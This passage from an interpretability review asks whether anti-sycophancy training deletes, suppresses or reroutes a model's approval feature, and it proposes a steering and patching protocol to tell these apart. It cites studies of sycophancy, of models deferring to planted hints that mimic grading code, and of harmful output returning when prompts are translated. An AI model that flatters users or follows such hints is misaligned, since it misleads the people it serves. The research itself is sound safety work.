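In a later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, found that damping toxic neurons explains only part of what DPO does. They repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO, and left everything else unchanged. If those neurons were responsible for DPO's full effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO, but it fell less.

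| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The scores for GPT-2 differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two groups measured toxicity with different tools. The toxic neurons mattered most in GPT-2, the only model in the earlier study.

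The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the MLP neurons, which can add up to as much as large shifts in a few neurons. Yang and colleagues identified some neurons that promote toxic language and fired less after DPO, and others that suppress it and fired more. DPO also shifted nearly half of all neurons slightly towards toxicity, so the improvement is the net effect of opposing changes that were each large in total.

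When the researchers changed all the neurons whose shifts had reduced toxicity, the original models' toxicity fell about as much as it had with DPO, somewhat more in GPT-2 and Mistral and somewhat less in Llama and Gemma. This confirms that the shifts are sufficient, but it is unsurprising because the neurons were chosen for shifting in a helpful direction. The small effect of the toxic neurons is more informative, though that result is also limited because the method gives each neuron the same average activation on every prompt, which could hide changes that depend on context, and treats toxicity as one direction. In a trial on GPT-2 with three directions, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

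| Study | What persisted | What changed | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | The result of the old computation, readable from activations | A few neurons that turn it into a new answer | Rerouting |
| Lee and colleagues | The toxic weight vectors | An offset from earlier layers, so toxic neurons fire less | Suppression before the feature is written |
| Yang and colleagues | Nearly all MLP weights, to within small changes | Slight shifts in neurons throughout the model | Weakening, with no separate suppressor |

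Only the counting study found a compact wrapper that researchers could cut out. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training method explains the difference. DPO penalises the model for departing from its original outputs, which may favour many small changes over a few large ones. The fine-tuning in the counting study had no such penalty. This explanation is a conjecture, and the studies also used different tasks and models. If the conjecture is right, supervised training on synthetic examples, which Wei and colleagues used against sycophancy, would be more likely than DPO to produce a compact wrapper.

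### Suppressed knowledge in larger models

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, supports this picture at a larger scale. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. One method lowered accuracy on the targeted text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single pass of fine-tuning on that text restored accuracy to about 77%. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also helped accuracy recover, but more slowly. The model's internal representations stayed largely intact throughout, which is important evidence because retraining on the targeted text could in principle teach it again.

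Old behaviour can also return without retraining. *TuCo* (2025), which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses, describes experiments in which researchers translated prompts into languages that fine-tuning had probably not covered. The models recovered some of their pretrained abilities and produced harmful content more readily, as expected if fine-tuning had added a suppressor that depends on the prompt's wording.

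But unlearning can do permanent damage. When Xu and colleagues applied many unlearning requests in a row with aggressive settings, some models lost both the targeted knowledge and the knowledge they should have kept, and retraining restored neither. Permanently removing only the targeted knowledge was much harder. They report one apparent case, which they call "seemingly irreversible" because another recovery method might still succeed.

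### When training does remove the representation

Whether a representation survives fine-tuning may depend on how long the fine-tuning lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar that offers several ways to write the same hidden symbol, much as a language has synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped writing the missing forms but could still interpret them in a prompt. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

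Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how the weights move. Their optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel and it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

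With $D = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, steady pressure takes 100 steps and random drift takes 10,000. Reducing the learning rate tenfold raises these to 1,000 and 1,000,000. In the experiments, the time until the models stopped writing the missing forms followed the formula for steady pressure, and the time until they stopped understanding them followed the formula for random drift. Removing the training pressure on forms that were already suppressed did not slow the loss of understanding, which is further evidence that random drift caused it.

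Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a small model that had learned English and French. During fine-tuning on English, it stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. The model could relearn French almost immediately before the deterioration, but much more slowly afterwards. A brief round of anti-sycophancy training at a low learning rate is therefore more likely to leave an old feature in place than a long one at a high rate. However, in the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which have up to 1.5 billion parameters, they saw this gap between the change in behaviour and the loss of representations only in limited cases. Step counts also don't carry over between models, so it is unknown whether Wei and colleagues' 1,000 steps would fall before or after the deterioration.

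Removal can also happen because features have to share space. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained a tiny network to compress 16 features into four numbers and rebuild them, and then trained it to stop reporting one of them. They scored how well the network's output separated inputs with that feature from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they froze the compressing layer, the suppression training lowered the score to about 0.5, and restoring a single constant in the output layer raised it to 0.82. When the compressing layer could also change, restoring that constant had no effect, and the training lowered the score of a linear classifier on the four numbers from 0.867 to 0.511.

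Training only the other 15 outputs could weaken the feature without any direct pressure on it, because the feature interfered with those outputs and keeping it no longer had any benefit. More flexible classifiers could still detect traces of it, so a linear classifier's failure to find a feature doesn't prove that the feature is gone. Samanta and colleagues' network is far simpler than a language model, but the experiment gives a reason to expect more deletion when training can change the layers that compute a feature than when it changes only what comes after them.

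Researchers can also make removal an explicit training goal. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trains language models that have memorised text against the internal signal that reveals the memorisation, recalculating the signal's direction as the model changes. It reports that this pushes a classifier's performance on new sequences below chance. This is strong evidence that the representation changed, although a classifier that is reliably wrong would still be picking up information. Ordinary anti-sycophancy training has no comparable objective, because it rewards answers regardless of how the model produces them.

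### A closer case: deferring to a planted hint

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the unwanted behaviour most like sycophancy. They trained models to follow hints that pointed to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question. Some hints attributed the answer to an authority, such as a senior researcher at MIT, and others imitated grading code or system notes. The researchers then trained the models to stop following the hints and checked whether later training brought the behaviour back.

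The table shows how often OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B switched from a correct answer to the hinted one. The rate had been 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after the model learned to follow hints. PEARL, the researchers' own method, starts some practice answers partway through a hint-following response so the model learns to recover.

| Training against the behaviour | Straight afterwards | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 hint-following examples |
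|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Comparison with the original model suggests that the results in the last column do not reflect the return of a hidden mechanism. The original model went from 26.1% to 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, a fifth of them without hints. The corrected models reached at most 36.3% after training on the same number, so there is no sign that they relearned the habit faster than the original learned it. This comparison is rough, however, because the training settings may have differed.

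The increase after unrelated training is more interesting, because nothing in those examples taught the model to follow hints. But the rates stayed well below the original 26.1%, so the model may have been drifting back towards its ordinary susceptibility. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the effect of supervised fine-tuning largely lasted, and the rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%. He and colleagues measured only behaviour, so we can't tell from their results whether a feature was weakened or suppressed.

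*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies fine-tuning that teaches one behaviour and unexpectedly brings out another. When the researchers first unlearned the unexpected behaviour, using 1,000 generated examples of it, its rate stayed at 0% throughout the later fine-tuning in every case. However, the later fine-tuning was not directly aimed at reviving the behaviour, so unlearning may have either deleted it or suppressed it robustly enough to withstand that training.

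### Does the analogy hold for sycophancy?

These studies make it plausible that anti-sycophancy training leaves some of an approval mechanism in place, but they don't establish it. Toxicity, as Lee and Yang and their colleagues measured it, is largely a matter of vocabulary, and single neurons can promote particular swear words. A sycophantic reply can be anything from the letter B to a page of praise. It is sycophantic because of how it relates to the user's view and to the answer the model would otherwise give. To produce such a reply, the model has to carry information from the user's words to its own, which attention heads do. Both toxicity studies concentrated on MLP neurons, whereas Pandey traced resistance to false claims to a small set of attention heads. O'Brien and colleagues did change sycophancy scores by training only selected units in the MLP input, but that does not show where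 unrestricted training would change the model.

The training data also act on the old behaviour differently in these cases. In the counting study, a wrapper formed because the old skill was useful for the new task. An approval feature might be useful in the same way, since a model could learn to answer more carefully when it detects what the user wants to hear. But anti-sycophancy examples repeatedly activate the feature and then penalise the answer it favours. The forms that Luo and colleagues' models eventually forgot never appeared in the fine-tuning text, so only random drift affected them. An approval feature might weaken much sooner, because training would steadily push against it.

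Some properties of a model also persist through training better than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with the assistants made from them. The direction for truthfulness was very similar in both, while the direction for refusing requests differed and transferred poorly from the base model to the assistant. For sycophancy, Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to claims, but giving in to a bare objection became common only after supervised fine-tuning. Later training might remove one of these habits and only suppress the other.

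Finally, most of these tests concern capabilities, whereas sycophancy is a tendency. Developers probably want a model to remain able to write a flattering letter on request. Because the model keeps this ability, reverse fine-tuning would quickly revive flattery even if no tendency to seek the user's approval remained. A better sign of a suppressed tendency would be agreement that returned on ordinary prompts after training that did not teach it, and rose higher than in a comparable model that had never been sycophantic.

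## Which interventions could tell deletion from suppression?

The obvious test for deletion is to put the feature back into the later model and see whether the old behaviour returns. Steering does this by adding a chosen amount of the feature's direction to the activation while the model runs.

In the toy model with layers 12 and 20, the agreement score is three times the approval strength at layer 20, minus 2. All three kinds of later model score −2. Suppose researchers add one unit of approval at layer 20. After deletion, the strength there rises from 0 to 1 and the score becomes 3 × 1 − 2 = +1, so the model agrees with the user again. The same happens after suppression, because the suppressor has already reduced the strength to 0 when the unit is added. After rerouting, the strength rises from 1 to 2, but its weight is 0, so the score stays at −2.

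Restored agreement therefore shows that the later layers can still use the feature. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still computes the feature, because the researchers supplied it themselves.

Steering at layer 12 can reveal more. If fine-tuning deleted the feature, the added unit reaches layer 20 and the model agrees. If a suppressor instead subtracts whatever approval is present, it removes the added unit before layer 20 and the score stays at −2. So if steering works at layer 20 but fails at layer 12, something between those layers is probably cancelling the feature, provided that the same addition reaches layer 20 in the earlier model. Success at layer 12 is less informative, because a suppressor that always subtracts exactly 1 would also let the added unit through.

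An intervention may also fail to restore agreement because the dose was wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* (2026) notes that a dose can be too weak to change the answer or so strong that it pushes activations outside their normal range, and that the right dose may vary between prompts. Researchers should therefore show that the same dose produces agreement in the earlier model before they attribute the failure to rerouting.

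A successful intervention doesn't identify the direction the model uses, either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a perpendicular component to a steering vector made no detectable difference to its effect on behaviour, across five traits and two model families. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point using refusal as an example. If changing an activation makes a model refuse, researchers have shown that the change has that effect on the tested prompts, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism.

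### Removing a feature or a component

Ablation removes something and tests whether the behaviour depends on it. To ablate a direction $\hat{v}$ of length 1, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

The earlier model is the first place to use this. Ablating the approval direction at layer 20 lowers the toy score from +1 to −2, so the model stops agreeing. If ablating a real candidate latent left the earlier model as sycophantic as before, there would be little point in asking what training did to that latent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) draws the same distinction for patches. A patch that restores a behaviour tests whether the patched activations are sufficient for it, and one that breaks a behaviour tests whether they are necessary.

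One intervention removes the component that training added to the later model. If that component is a suppressor, removing it brings the approval strength at layer 20 to 1 and returns the score to +1. After deletion or rerouting, there is no suppressor to remove. Removal is much better evidence than steering because it doesn't inject the feature, so if the feature reappears, the later model must have computed it.

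A real component may have other useful functions, so researchers would do better to replace only its output along the approval direction, using what the earlier model's version of the component would write along that direction from the same input. They also have to restrict the test to components that write against the approval direction, because restoring a component that used to write the feature would bring agreement back even if the feature had been deleted.

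The evidence has to show both agreement returning and the approval strength at layer 20 rising in the same run, because agreement can return for other reasons. For example, silencing the attention heads that Pandey studied also raises sycophancy, but those heads carry the signal that the user's claim is false. In the toy model, they would be part of the −2 that favours the correct answer.

A component can also matter even if removing it changes little. Pandey found that in models with 70 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages no longer showed that the heads were necessary, although patching their activations still restored the behaviour. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in larger models. A suppressor spread over several heads could likewise keep working if researchers removed the heads one at a time.

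Sycophancy may also depend on more than one place in the network. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), an intervention at layer 15 on the prompt's tokens closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour on 300 new questions. A different intervention at layer 20 during the response closed 21.0%, and the two together closed 74.9%. If the researchers had tested only one of these places, they would have underestimated how much sycophancy they could control.

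### Patching activations between the two models

Cross-model patching runs both models on the same prompt and copies activations from one into the other. This is possible because the later model started as a copy of the earlier one, so their activations still have roughly compatible coordinates.

Copying activations from the earlier model into the later one has the same weakness as steering, since it supplies the missing feature. Copying the later model's activation into the earlier model is more useful. The earlier model's upper layers then finish the answer, and they can turn the approval feature into agreement if the activation still contains it.

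The table gives the toy scores for each intervention. "Layer 20" means the activation just before layer 20 reads it.

| What training did | Add one unit of approval at layer 20 of the later model | Remove the suppressor from the later model | Put the later model's layer 12 activation into the earlier model | Put the later model's layer 20 activation into the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +1 | nothing to remove | −2 | −2 |
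| Suppression | +1 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Rerouting | −2 | nothing to remove | +1 | +1 |

The last two columns distinguish all three explanations without requiring researchers to find the suppressor first. This works only if the earlier model's upper layers can't rebuild the approval feature. The user's words leave traces in the residual stream, so a real model might rebuild the feature at layer 15, and agreement would then return even after deletion. To check for this, researchers can patch in the earlier model's own layer 12 activation with the approval direction removed. If the model still agrees, its upper layers don't depend on the feature at layer 12, and patching there can't tell deletion from suppression.

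*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested all four combinations of lower and upper layers from a base model and a model fine-tuned from it. It measured how much higher the logit (the raw score for a possible next token) was for the fine-tuned model's preferred token than for the base model's. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, switching to the instruction-tuned upper layers raised this difference by 0.76 with the base model's lower layers and by 2.44 with the instruction-tuned ones. The changes to the upper layers therefore had a much larger effect when combined with the changes to the lower layers. In OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the corresponding numbers were 3.43 and 3.28, so the upper layers had about the same effect with either set of lower layers.

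If anti-sycophancy training resembles instruction tuning in this respect, a single swap could be misleading. In the earlier mixed example, training weakens the feature to 0.6 at layer 12, subtracts another 0.4 before layer 20, and reduces the weight from 3 to 2. Switching to the later model's upper layers lowers the score by 1.8 if the lower layers come from the earlier model, but by 1.4 if they come from the later one. For pure deletion, suppression or rerouting, the two drops are equal. Unequal drops suggest that training changed both sides of the cut, although equal drops don't rule this out.

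Mixing two models could also produce an artificial result if their coordinates had drifted apart. When Zhou corrected for any overall rotation between the models, the average interaction (the difference between the two effects) changed only from 1.609 to 1.615. As a further check, patching a model's own activation back into itself reproduced its output exactly.

Researchers can patch a whole activation or only part of it. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps the whole activation at one layer between a base model and its preference-tuned version, which can locate an effect but not attribute it to one feature. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching a set of coordinates chosen on theoretical grounds from a fine-tuned model raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while patching a small set of directions chosen from the differences between the models raised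 it to 73.0%. If patching a single approval latent has no effect, researchers should try a few of the main directions in which the models differ before concluding that the layer is irrelevant.

### Restoring erased concepts in image generators

The most careful published attempt to restore a removed feature comes from image generation. Concept erasure edits a text-to-image model so that it stops drawing something, such as cats, but still draws everything else. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether values from the original model could bring the concept back. The study combined six erasure methods with 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough prompts on which the original model drew the concept and the edited one did not.

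They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on the same city sidewalk. An SAE trained only on the original model's activations then encoded both models. For each feature they calculated

$$V = A\,(1 - R)$$

where $A$ measures how consistently the feature distinguishes the two prompts in the original model and $R$ is the share of that difference that survives the edit. A feature with $A = 5$ scores 4.5 if a tenth of the difference survives and 0.5 if nine tenths do. They took the 30 highest-scoring features and added the original model's average difference on those features to the edited model's activations at every step of drawing the image. The direction stayed the same for all prompts. Three of the five kinds of scene served to find the features, one to choose the dose, and the last to test the result.

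One important control put the same values on randomly chosen features, and another used features whose difference had survived the edit. With one rule for choosing where to inject, an automatic detector found the concept in an average of 22% of images with the weakened features, 4% with the surviving ones and 2% with random ones. A combination counted as recovered if it beat its random control by at least 20 percentage points and passed a significance test. Of 67 combinations, 22 recovered under this injection rule and 37 under another. Objects and nudity recovered far more often than artistic styles and copyrighted characters.

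Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they made some of their choices after seeing some test results. They therefore repeated one cat experiment with new scenes and all settings fixed in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images after the injection and in none with random features or no injection. This effect is clear but misses the 20-point threshold. The detector is strict, and even the original model passed it in only 21 of 48 images. Human raters saw a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images with the injection, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control. In a small trial on a newer image model, the injection did only slightly better than random features, with 11 of 48 against 8 of 48.

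Another control shows why recovery can't prove that the edited model kept its own concept of a cat. Shi and colleagues applied an earlier version of the cat direction to 40 prompts that asked for a dog. Cats appeared in 29 of the images, compared with 2 without the injection and 3 with the random control, so the direction can produce a cat even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. They leave open whether the edit weakened the concept, bypassed its pathway, or removed it from a model that can still draw a cat when given the information.

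In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a firmer conclusion from a similar test on image classifiers. They treat recovery of a class as evidence that unlearning only suppressed it, and conclude that most of the 12 methods they tested only suppressed classes. But their formula adds ten times the difference between the original and unlearned values, so a feature that fell from 1 to 0 comes back at 10. Even a model retrained from a general pretrained checkpoint, with all bird images removed from the fine-tuning data, went from 0% to between 96% and 100% accuracy on birds, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues think the model inherited bird features from pretraining, which is plausible, but a strong enough injection could produce the same result even if the model had no such features.

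They also call a layer-resetting method true deletion, because nothing they injected restored the class. But the toy model suggests that restoration works even after deletion, as long as the later layers can still read the feature, and fails when they can't. If the method reset the layers that read the class features, the failure to restore the class doesn't show whether the features themselves are gone.

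The recovery rates are unlikely to carry over to language models, because five of the six erasure methods in Shi and colleagues' experiments changed only the parts that connect the text to the image, while anti-sycophancy training can change every layer. The controls carry over well, with questions on which nobody has expressed an opinion replacing the dog prompt. If adding the approval direction makes the later model endorse false claims in answer to such questions too, restored agreement under pressure is weak evidence that it still computes approval.

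### Active features that matter no more than usual

A feature can be especially active in the situations of interest without being especially important there. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied a language model that reads simulated logs of office workers' activity. Days that the model predicts poorly count as suspicious. The features came from an SAE trained on the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, so this is also a form of model diffing. Angdembay selected the five features that were most active on days of scripted misuse relative to ordinary workers' days, and tested them on 35 workers not used in the selection.

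Removing the five features made the model worse at predicting behaviour on misuse days, by 4.28 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of surprise) more than removing five other active features did, so the model did use them. But relative to the same control, the removal did less damage on misuse days than on matched normal days, by 4.60 thousandths of a nat per token. The model therefore relied on the features no more on misuse days than on normal days, even though they were selected for being active on misuse days.

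The selection also depended on the comparison group. In an exploratory analysis of a second dataset, changing the reference workers or giving each worker equal weight changed many of the selected features. The original five were active on only 14 of 73 new misuse days, all from two people. The features selected with equal weights were active more widely, but one person still accounted for most of the difference that led to their selection.

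The same could happen with sycophancy. If the prompts with social pressure all come from professors and the neutral ones from casual users, the top latent may represent academic language. If removing it from the earlier model reduced agreement equally with and without pressure, the latent would affect answers in general, and its higher activity under pressure would not make it an approval feature.

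Controls have a similar problem. Angdembay compared each removal with the most similar edit that left the chosen features intact, and "most similar" depends on how much weight each neuron gets. In 33 of 34 runs, changing the weights in the least favourable direction, by at most 18% of the distance between the two standard weightings, removed at least 58% of the measured effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size left most of the effect in place. Finding such unfavourable weights requires knowing the outcome, so researchers can largely guard against the problem by fixing their weights in advance.

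### A proposed protocol

The protocol below is a proposal. Nobody appears to have carried it out on a model trained against sycophancy.

1. **Checkpoints.** Use the assistant before correction, the assistant after it, and a control with the same amount of unrelated training. A trial run on a deliberately flattering model, such as the one in AuditBench, would come with a reference for real absence, namely the original checkpoint. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) had such a reference for language-model unlearning. At the same level of forgetting, methods that simply made the unwanted text less likely ended up about twice as far from the reference as methods that aimed to restore it.

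2. **Prompts.** Write each question in several versions: with no opinion, with the user's opinion, and with the same claim from a textbook. The user should be right in half of them, because Ma and colleagues found that training against sycophancy can also make a model ignore good evidence. Factual claims and matters of opinion need separate results, since Pandey found that agreement on the two uses overlapping heads but directions almost at right angles. Divide the questions by subject and wording into one set for choosing latents, one for choosing doses and one for the final test.

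3. **Candidate latents.** Train crosscoders at several layers, including one low enough to catch the feature soon after the earlier model writes it. Rank latents by the difference between matched prompts, with equal weight for each subject, and then fix the list. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) checks that its features follow traits such as flattery and submissive language more closely than an equally large random set does. But politeness and positive sentiment are also among those traits, so an approval latent needs a further test on polite replies that disagree with the user.

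4. **Test on the earlier model.** Ablate each candidate with and without social pressure. Keep the candidate only if agreement falls clearly more under pressure. Then find the smallest dose that produces agreement on prompts where the earlier model normally disagrees.

5. **Interventions on the later model.** Add the direction at each layer, including on prompts without any opinion. Remove components that write against it, singly and in groups. Patch activations in both directions at each layer, first the candidate direction, then the main difference directions, and then the whole activation. Patch each model into itself to check the code, and run everything on the control model as well.

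6. **Control edits.** Repeat each intervention with several random directions of equal size and with other latents that are about as active. This matters because random directions worked as well as the sycophancy direction at stronger doses in Wang and colleagues' largest Qwen3.5 model. After every edit, encode the activation again to see what actually changed. When Angdembay removed five features, some of the five that had been inactive became active on other tokens.

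7. **Outcomes.** Measure the log-odds of the user's answer against the correct one, and not only how often the answer flips. Decide on this in advance, because Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that a different metric can lead to different conclusions about which components matter. Check accuracy on plain questions, and check that the text still makes sense. *From Stories to Features* (2026) scores steered answers from 0 to 2 for the intended concept, relevance and fluency, and combines them with a harmonic mean, so a fluent and relevant answer without the concept gets 0, as does sycophantic gibberish.

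Researchers should also decide in advance how small an effect counts as no effect. Pandey did this for the classifier that detects false claims, treating a change of up to 0.05 in its score, in either direction, as no effect. Without this margin, researchers would tend to favour deletion after a small, noisy experiment simply because it failed to find the feature.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
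|---|---|
| Deletion | The later model's activations make the earlier model's upper layers agree, and removing the approval direction from those activations stops the agreement. |
| Suppression | The approval strength in the later model matches the earlier model's at every layer up to the one that reads it, or is already absent where the earlier model first writes it. |
| Rerouting | Adding approval at an ordinary dose just before the layer that reads it raises agreement as much in the later model as in the earlier one. |
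| The latent drives sycophancy at all | Ablating it in the earlier model leaves agreement under pressure unchanged. |

These results still can't rule out suppression within the block that writes the feature. Patching the outputs of individual heads and neurons in that block would reduce this uncertainty.

Steering also helps test whether training only strengthened the correct answer, changing the −2 in the toy score to −5. Patching can't distinguish this from rerouting, because the later model's layer 20 activation makes the earlier model agree in both cases. But each unit of approval added to the later model would raise its score by 3 if training only strengthened the correct answer, and by 0 after rerouting. Researchers should try several doses and measure how steeply agreement rises, since a single weak dose might leave the later model disagreeing with the user in both cases.

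## What do current comparison methods miss?

Interventions can only test latents that a comparison has already found. If the crosscoder's dictionary doesn't include the change that made a model less sycophantic, researchers could test every candidate latent and still miss it. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B suggest that this is a real risk.

### Behaviour in the reconstruction error

These experiments use the same test as the earlier comparison of L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. Researchers add part of the difference between the models to the base model's activation, let the chat model's remaining layers finish the prediction, and measure how much closer this brings the prediction to the real chat model's.

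KL divergence measures the gap. If the patched model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the real chat model gives it $q(v)$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two models agree on every probability. Suppose a user makes a false claim and the only possible replies are "yes" and "no". The chat model gives "yes" a probability of 10%, and the patched model with nothing added gives it 50%, so the divergence is 0.51. If an addition lowers the patched model's probability of "yes" to 25%, the divergence falls to 0.09, which closes 82% of the gap.

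The difference between the two activations has a part that the crosscoder reconstructs and a part that it misses. Writing $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$ for the reconstruction error in each model,

$$h^{\text{later}} - h^{\text{earlier}} = \left(\hat{h}^{\text{later}} - \hat{h}^{\text{earlier}}\right) + \left(\varepsilon^{\text{later}} - \varepsilon^{\text{earlier}}\right)$$

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* splits the difference between the two models' activations into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Adding either part alone to the base activation closed 60% of the gap between the models' predictions. The part that no latent describes therefore affected the predictions as much as the part researchers can inspect.

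The two shares add up to more than 100% because the divergence doesn't fall in proportion to what is added. In the yes/no example, suppose the odds of "no" have to rise from 1:1 to 9:1 and each part alone triples them. Either part then lowers the probability of "yes" to 25% and removes 82% of the divergence, so the shares sum to 164%. They can also sum to less than 100%, for example when a later layer responds only if both parts are present. A score of 60% for the error therefore doesn't mean that the crosscoder missed 60% of the change in behaviour.

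Minder and colleagues ran the same test on 512 chat conversations. Over full responses, the reconstruction closed 59% of the gap and the error closed slightly more. Near the start of a response, where the gap was over three times as large, the error closed much less of it than the reconstruction did. The crosscoder captured how a reply begins better than how it continues, so it might be less useful for studying flattery that runs through a long essay review. The test also skipped the first token of each response, which is often the whole answer in a multiple-choice test.

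A comparison method could score high on ordinary conversations and still fail completely on sycophancy, because a change that affects very few tokens adds almost nothing to the average gap. Researchers should repeat the test on prompts with false claims and measure how far the reconstruction moves the log-odds of the user's answer.

Reconstruction error cannot reliably replace such a test. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trained 48 crosscoders on a model that had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. The reconstructions from all 48 improved the model's tool use, perhaps because they left out irrelevant noise, but the size of the improvement had almost no correlation (0.08) with reconstruction error. A reconstruction can therefore change behaviour by itself, so researchers would need to check whether theirs makes a model more or less sycophantic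 before patching anything between models.

### Training on the difference itself

A simple alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two activations, $h^{\text{later}} - h^{\text{earlier}}$. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) calls this a differential SAE, or diff-SAE. In the Gemma experiment described in *What We Learned*, the diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while its error closed only 30%.

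A crosscoder can reconstruct each model fairly well and still get the difference wrong. The squared error in the difference is

$$\|\varepsilon^{\text{later}} - \varepsilon^{\text{earlier}}\|^2 = \|\varepsilon^{\text{later}}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{\text{earlier}}\|^2 - 2\,\varepsilon^{\text{later}}\cdot\varepsilon^{\text{earlier}}$$

The crosscoder's loss includes the first two terms on the right but not the last. If both errors have length 1, the loss is the same whether they point the same way or opposite ways, but the squared error in the difference is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. In a comment below the post, one of its authors proposes adding the last term to the loss with an adjustable weight. Kassem and colleagues use a difference loss for a similar purpose.

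The diff-SAE also had many more latents that counted as specific to the chat model, which might have given it an unfair advantage, so the researchers trained a small one with 2,304 latents. It closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, and 37% or 55% with only the chat-specific ones, depending on how strict the cut-off was. The crosscoder closed roughly 10% to 20% with its chat-specific latents. These results come from one pair of models and a large change, from base model to assistant, so the diff-SAE's advantage may not carry over to anti-sycophancy training.

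Subtraction also discards information needed to tell deletion from weakening. If training weakens the approval feature from 1.0 to 0.3, the difference is −0.7, the same as if training had deleted a feature with a strength of 0.7. A diff-SAE gets the same input in both cases. It would also get that input if the approval feature was inactive on the prompt in the earlier model and training added a push of 0.7 in the opposite direction. Researchers could use a diff-SAE to find the direction that changed, then measure how strongly each model's own activations point along it.

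Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), who describe their diff-SAEs in *SAE on activation differences*, start from the models' behaviour instead. They find the tokens on which the two models' predictions differ most, then look for latents that reduce the difference. They call their findings preliminary, but the approach would suit sycophancy well, because the relevant tokens are those where one model agrees with the user and the other doesn't.

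### Changes in the computation

Like crosscoders, diff-SAEs don't directly show rerouting, but transcoder adapters can capture part of it. An adapter $T$ is a small network with sparse features that runs beside each MLP block of the earlier model and learns what fine-tuning added to the block's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\text{later}}(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}^{\text{earlier}}(x) + T(x)$$

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* applies this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The replacement model combines the earlier model's MLP blocks, the adapters, and the later model's attention and other weights. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

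| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Earlier model | 39.2% |
| Later model with the earlier model's MLP blocks | 28.5% |
| The same, with adapters | 9.2% to 13.6% |
| The same, with retrained MLP blocks instead of adapters | 8.5% |

The adapters needed only 0.1 to 10 active features per token in each layer. On reasoning benchmarks, they typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. An automated judge classed only about 8% of the features as directly related to reasoning, and far more as related to general language or technical subjects.

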